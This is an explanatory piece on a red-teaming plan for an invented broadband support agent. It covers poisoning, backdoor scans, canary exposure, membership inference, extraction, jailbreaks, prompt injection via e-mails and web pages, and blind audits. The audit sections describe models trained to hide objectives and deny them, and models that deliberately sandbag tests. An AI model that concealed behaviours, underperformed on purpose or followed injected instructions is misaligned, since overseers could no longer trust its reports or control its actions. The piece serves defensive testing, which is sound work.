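No single defence is enough, so a company has to test how well its combination of defences works. A red team does this by attacking a system with its owner's permission. One programme can cover poisoning, extraction and jailbreaks, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a broadband provider wants an AI agent to handle customer support. It downloads an open-weight chat model and fine-tunes it on 60,000 past conversations between customers and its staff. The agent can look up accounts, read and send e-mails, and issue refunds.

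The company can't judge this agent's weaknesses from published success rates. When Li and colleagues ran various fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions, the results depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with its size. Earlier work had reported that a backdoor planted in one language worked almost perfectly in others on larger models, but this transfer between languages failed completely on the models Li and colleagues tested, which had 1 billion to 4 billion weights.

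### The plan

The company fine-tunes several copies of the model. The test copies train on the customer records plus some planted material, which includes canaries and harmless test backdoors. Canaries are unique made-up details, such as a fake customer's refund code, and the company later checks whether the model memorized them. One test backdoor might make the model add a fixed polite sentence whenever a made-up product name appears. The release copy trains without any planted material. The company also keeps 1,000 randomly chosen conversations out of every copy's training data.

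| Test | Access needed | Measure | Pass threshold | Owner | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the data | Records and supplier contracts | Sampled records with a known author | All of 3,000 | Data team | Remove untraceable records |
| Scanning the base model | Weights | Test backdoors found, and any unexplained triggers | At least 9 of 10 found, none unexplained | Security team | Choose another base model |
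| Poisoning dose | Test copies and their training data | Fewest poisoned records that plant a working backdoor | More than any one person could supply | Security team | Cap and review each person's records |
| Canaries | Test copy, with token probabilities | Exposure (how highly the model ranks the planted code) | Below 10 for every canary | Privacy team | Delete similar details, or train for fewer passes |
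| Membership inference | Release copy, with token probabilities | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | At most 2% | Privacy team | Remove duplicates, or train for fewer passes |
| Extraction | Release copy, with and without token probabilities | Real customers' details recovered | None | Privacy team | Delete the details and retrain from the base model |
| Jailbreaks | An ordinary customer account | Forbidden goals reached within 500 attempts each | None | Misuse team | Train more refusals and restrict the agent's tools |
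| Prompt injection | E-mails and web pages that the agent reads | Attempts that cause a forbidden action | None of 3,000 | Security team | Restrict the agent's tools |

These thresholds are only examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on what the system is for. The company should set its thresholds before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

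### Who can write to the data

The data team begins by listing everyone who can affect what the model learns. The list includes the base model's publisher and anyone who got text into its pretraining data. It also includes the customers and staff who wrote the support conversations, with some of the staff perhaps at an outsourced call centre, and any contractor who cleaned or labelled the records. Li and colleagues add the publishers of adapters, small sets of extra weights that people share online. Merging an adapter into a model also brings in any backdoor the adapter contains.

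The team then estimates how many records each person could have supplied, and whether anyone else read them. A call-centre worker who handles 40 conversations a day could reach the *SilentCall* minimum of 750 poisoned examples in 19 working days. But the 750 figure comes from a different model and a different planted behaviour, so the company needs to find its own minimum by training separate copies of its model with the test backdoor planted in 100, 300 and 1,000 records. A customer is less dangerous, because customers don't write the replies that the model learns to give.

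Anyone who can reach the agent after launch also belongs on the list, including people who can e-mail the support address or edit a page the agent reads. If the company plans to train its next model on the agent's conversations, these people can also add text to that model's training data.

### Checking the base model

The security team compares the downloaded file's hash with the publisher's, then scans the weights for backdoor triggers. It should do both before the company pays for fine-tuning, and repeat the scan afterwards, because training on the customer records could add a backdoor.

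A scan that finds nothing is reassuring only if the scanner would have found a backdoor had there been one. To check this, the team puts a different test backdoor into each of 10 copies of the model and counts how many the scanner finds. Microsoft's scanner had to be told in its last step what kind of behaviour to look for, and this company mainly fears unauthorized refunds and leaked account details. Some of the test backdoors should therefore make the agent call a dummy refund tool that does nothing, because that is closer to the real danger than adding a polite sentence.

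Even if the scanner finds 9 of the 10, its true detection rate for backdoors like these could be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. It could be even lower for a backdoor planted in pretraining, which the model may have memorized less strongly. The team should delete the test copies afterwards so that nobody deploys one by mistake.

### Measuring memorization with canaries

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure of memorization called exposure. The tester inserts a random code into the training data, then has the trained model calculate the probability of every code that could have been there. Ranking the codes from most to least probable gives:

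exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the real code)

Suppose the training data gives a fake customer a refund code of four random digits, so there are 10,000 candidates. If the model ranks the real code first, the exposure is log2(10,000) − log2(1), or about 13.3, the highest possible score. If it ranks the code 100th, the exposure is about 6.6. If it ranks the code 5,000th, the exposure is 1, which is typical of a model that has memorized nothing. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need.

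The threshold of 10 in the plan allows for luck. A code scores 10 or more only if it ranks ninth or better, which has a 0.09% chance if the model memorized nothing. With 64 canaries, at least one would do so by luck in about 5.6% of tests. Longer codes would need a different threshold, because the maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates and is about 30 for nine digits.

A model can rank a code first without being likely to output it. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, a small model ranked a nine-digit canary first out of a billion candidates. The canary began with 2, but the model's most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding wouldn't have produced the canary. An attacker who searched more widely could have found it. The company should therefore report both the exposure and whether the model outputs the code.

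Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an e-mail. Its model had trained on the e-mails of millions of users. The researchers inserted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times, and even the most repeated one reached an exposure of only 10, too low for their extraction methods to recover it. Google has since published similar tests. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google reported testing PaLM 2 for canaries and measuring how often Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 reproduced real training passages.

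### Choosing canaries that resemble real secrets

Badly chosen canaries can make a leaky model look safe. Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on about 10,000 banking queries, a case close to the broadband provider's. Each canary had a fake customer name and a four-digit reference number, and the model had to learn to include the number in its reply. The researchers left the number in the customer's message in some training runs and blanked it out in others. They always blanked it out when they tested for memorization.

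The median exposure reached its maximum with 16 repetitions when the number was missing from the message in training, but stayed below 1.2 even after 64 when the number was visible. Storing the number does little to improve a model's predictions if the model can copy it from the message. When the researchers put a different number in the message, the models trained with visible numbers copied the new one every time.

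In the support records, a customer often types an account number and a staff member repeats it. The model is less likely to memorize that number than a refund code that the staff member looked up in another system. The company therefore needs some canaries that appear in both the customer's message and the reply, and others that appear only in the reply. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained their models only on the replies. If the company's software also trains on customers' messages, the company also needs canaries that appear only in those messages.

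The timing matters too. These are the median exposures for canaries that appeared eight times, depending on where in the training run they appeared:

| Position in training | Updates of constant size | Updates that shrink over time |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

Because updates shrink as training goes on, placing canaries only at the end would have made it look as if the model memorized almost nothing. The company should spread its canaries through the training run as the real records are spread.

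Canaries also affect one another. In another test on the banking data, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, and 13.29, the maximum, when other canaries appeared more often. The study doesn't establish why. The company should therefore repeat its canaries about as often as its real records repeat details. The result is also a reason to leave canaries out of the release copy, because they might make the model memorize more about real customers.

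### Testing for leaks during training

The privacy team tests several checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to see when leakage begins. Stopping training earlier may not prevent leakage, because Carlini and colleagues found that memorization began early, well before the model reached its best performance.

For membership inference, the 1,000 held-back conversations provide a fair comparison that outsiders usually lack. The base model is a good reference model because it has never seen the company's private records. The team compares each conversation's loss under the two models and sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of the held-back conversations. The acceptable true-positive rate depends on what membership reveals. Revealing that somebody once contacted a broadband provider does little harm, but a hospital would need a much stricter limit.

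For extraction, the team gives the model the beginning of a real conversation and calculates the probability that it would produce the rest. This can reveal memorized text that chat training is hiding, which a new jailbreak might bring out. The team then attacks the model as an outsider would, with prompts alone, to see what an attacker could get today with known methods. The team should also test the exact version that the company deploys, because compressing a model's weights can change what it reveals.

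### Attacking the finished agent

The red team attacks a copy of the whole system with fake accounts and fake money. A tester with an ordinary customer account tries to get a refund that the company doesn't owe, or another customer's address. A second tester hides instructions in an e-mail or on a help page, and a colleague then asks the agent for help with something unrelated.

Testers can often judge the results from the system's own records. If the agent issued a refund, it appears in the payment log, so testers don't need another language model to decide whether the attack worked. They can also use the log to check whether an agent that promised a refund actually paid it. An unpaid promise still matters, because a customer might hold the company to it.

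The team should also combine attacks. It can e-mail a test backdoor's trigger to a test copy of the agent and see whether any filter stops the message. If a jailbreak works, the team can use it to ask the test copy for the canary codes.

More refusal training may stop the prompts that succeeded, but limits on the agent's tools can also help against prompts nobody has tried. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), argues that companies should limit in advance what a fooled agent can reach. For example, the payment system could require a person to approve any refund over $50, whether the request came from a jailbreak, a prompt injection or a backdoor.

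### When every attack fails

Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate, p, at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

An attacker who makes 500 attempts at a 1% success rate has a 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, chance of succeeding at least once. A test result of 0 successes in 300 attempts is compatible with that 1% rate, so almost any persistent attacker might still be able to break the agent.

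For an attacker with 500 attempts to succeed less than 5% of the time, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.01%. To show this, the company would need about 29,200 failures in a row, which a program could test but human testers could not. If all 3,000 prompt injections in the plan failed, the company could conclude only that the rate is below 0.1%, and at 0.1% an attacker with 500 attempts would still succeed 39% of the time. The company therefore needs the refund limit even if the agent passes this test.

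The attempts also have to be independent. If testers send 10 different prompts 30 times each, they have made 300 attempts but tried only 10 prompts. If all 10 fail every time, up to 26% of similar prompts could still work.

The same calculation applies to tracing the training data. If the data team finds a known author for all of 300 randomly chosen records, up to 600 of the 60,000 records (1%) could still be untraceable. That is close to the 750 poisoned examples in *SilentCall*. Tracing all of 3,000 randomly chosen records would lower that limit to about 60.

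All of these limits assume that real attacks will resemble the tests, so they may not hold when an attacker invents a new jailbreak. Schwarzschild and colleagues similarly warn that a different prompt might still extract a canary code that their tests failed to recover.

### Why prompting can't rule out a hidden trigger

This kind of calculation works much less well for a backdoor. If the trigger isn't in any of the test prompts, the backdoor's success rate in the test will be close to 0%, however many prompts the team sends. It could still be 100% for the attacker, who knows the trigger.

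Random guessing doesn't help much either. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a billion different guesses would cover only about 3 in every 100 trillion possible five-token strings, and the trigger may not be a fixed string.

Prompting can still find triggers that occur in ordinary work, such as a common file path, if the test prompts resemble that work closely enough. For other triggers, the company has to rely on knowing who wrote its data, scanning the weights and limiting what the agent can do, none of which proves that a backdoor is absent.

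### Blind audits with planted flaws

The company also needs to know whether its red team would notice an unexpected flaw. In a blind audit, someone plants a flaw in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one planted flaw.

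Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made 10 guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many text fragments for the target to continue outside its chat format. But the results depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

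Some tools made the auditing agent less successful. One altered the target's internal activity to make its answers more honest, but the target then often reported faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

One of the hidden behaviours resembled a backdoor with an ordinary trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this. A tool that had the model write the users' messages worked much better, because some of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's trigger scanner relies on a similar tendency of models to reveal their own triggers.

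False alarms can be as serious as missed flaws. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests of ability. The other three were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors, such as switching languages. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having flagged all three honest models and missed one of the dishonest ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Flipping a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

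An engineer outside the red team could prepare the broadband provider's blind audit, planting flaws in some copies of the agent and only harmless oddities in others. The engineer could also hide canaries without telling the extraction testers, then count how many the testers recover.

A small audit is enough to show that a method is bad, but not that it is good. If the red team finds all of five planted flaws, it could still miss up to 45% of similar ones. It would have to find 29 out of 29 to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses no more than about 10%. Real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones.

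### Classifying the findings

Standard names let the company compare its findings with other people's. NIST's guide groups attacks by what they damage, such as a system's integrity or people's privacy. OWASP ranks risks by importance, and SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 ranking. The table shows where the attacks fit best.

| Attack | NIST | OWASP 2026 |
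|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Data poisoning, under availability and integrity | Data and model poisoning (5th) |
| Backdoor | Backdoor poisoning, under integrity and privacy | Data and model poisoning (5th) |
| Membership inference | Its own entry, under privacy | Sensitive information disclosure (2nd) |
| Training-data extraction | Data extraction, under privacy | Sensitive information disclosure (2nd) |
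| Jailbreak | Prompt injection, the only entry under misuse | Prompt injection (1st) |
| Instructions hidden in a web page or e-mail | Indirect prompt injection, under availability, integrity and privacy | Prompt injection (1st) |

The term "prompt injection" causes the most confusion. OWASP uses it for any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer didn't intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That includes a jailbreak typed by the user. NIST has a separate entry for instructions hidden in other material, and this distinction is more useful here because the two attacks need different fixes. The company can close the account of a customer who types jailbreaks, but a customer whose agent reads a malicious web page has done nothing wrong.

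A third system, MITRE ATLAS, is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI. It can help a red team plan the steps of an attack, whereas NIST's categories are better for describing the damage. OWASP (2026) maps its risks to both, so a team that starts with an OWASP category can look up the related entries in the other two.

OWASP's order is a poor guide to how much testing each attack deserves. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* shows data and model poisoning fourth in the 2025 list. It fell to fifth in 2026, while prompt injection stayed first despite relatively few recorded incidents. Bargury says the 2026 edition was the first to compare experts' rankings with a large body of incident data. But incident data probably undercounts poisoning, which is hard to trace.

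An attack can also belong in several categories. If a poisoned record makes the agent reveal a customer's address when it reads a certain phrase, the cause is poisoning and the damage is to privacy. The company should log the cause and the damage separately, so that both the team that cleans the data and the team that protects customers can find the attack.

### One programme or separate teams?

A joint programme saves work because many of the tests use the same weights, training records and test system. It also helps the company recognize findings that one team might overlook. For example, if the model keeps writing out the same odd phrase during an extraction test, a privacy specialist might ignore it because it contains no personal data, but a backdoor specialist would recognize it as a possible trigger.

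The teams' fixes can also interfere with each other. The misuse team might add thousands of refusals based on real conversations, and those extra copies could make the model memorize more customer details. The privacy team might then remove duplicates and accidentally delete refusals the model needed. The company should therefore rerun all the tests after any retraining, which is easier with a shared schedule. The privacy team should also run its membership test on a poisoned test copy, because Wang and Luan cite research in which poisoning greatly increased this kind of leak.

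But the privacy team needs real customer records, and giving jailbreak testers access to records they don't need would create a privacy risk. The work also requires different skills, since somebody who writes good jailbreaks may know little about the statistics of membership inference. And a joint team might spend most of its time on jailbreaks, because they give results the same day, while canaries have to be inserted before training starts.

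On balance, the broadband provider should run one programme but keep specialists in charge of each test. The specialists would share a plan, a test system and a record of findings, but only the privacy team would see customer data. One person should have the authority to delay the launch if any test fails. A small company may have only two or three people for all of this work, so it could hire an outsider for the blind audit.

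### Handling customers' data and telling people about leaks

A successful extraction test produces a new copy of somebody's private information. The privacy team can reduce this risk by developing its methods on canaries and using real records only once the methods work. It should run the tests on machines it controls and shouldn't send the outputs to another company's chatbot for scoring, because that would share customers' details with an outsider.

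The shared record of findings can give the number of the matching training record, the kind of information and the length of the match instead of the leaked text. Hashing the leaked details wouldn't protect them well, because a computer can quickly hash every ten-digit telephone number until one matches. A prompt that makes the model leak is nearly as sensitive as the leak, so the team should store these prompts under the same restrictions as customer records. Testers should never try an extracted password or telephone number to see whether it works.

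Before testing, the company should decide with its lawyers whom it would have to tell about a leak and how soon. If customer details leaked only from an unreleased checkpoint, and only to the privacy team, the company may be able to delete the checkpoint and retrain without any outsider having seen the data. If the deployed agent can leak the same details, the company should restrict the agent at once and search its logs for answers that contained those details. It can then tell the affected customers what information came out, when, and what they can do about it.

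Some findings concern the base model, so they affect other companies too. The usual approach is to tell the publisher privately and allow time for a repair before publishing. The researchers who extracted text from ChatGPT and other chatbots allowed 90 days. Open weights are harder to handle because companies that have already downloaded them can't protect themselves until someone warns them. The publisher may also have planted a backdoor itself, in which case the company should report it to the website that hosts the model, and the public warning should identify the affected file by its hash without giving the trigger.
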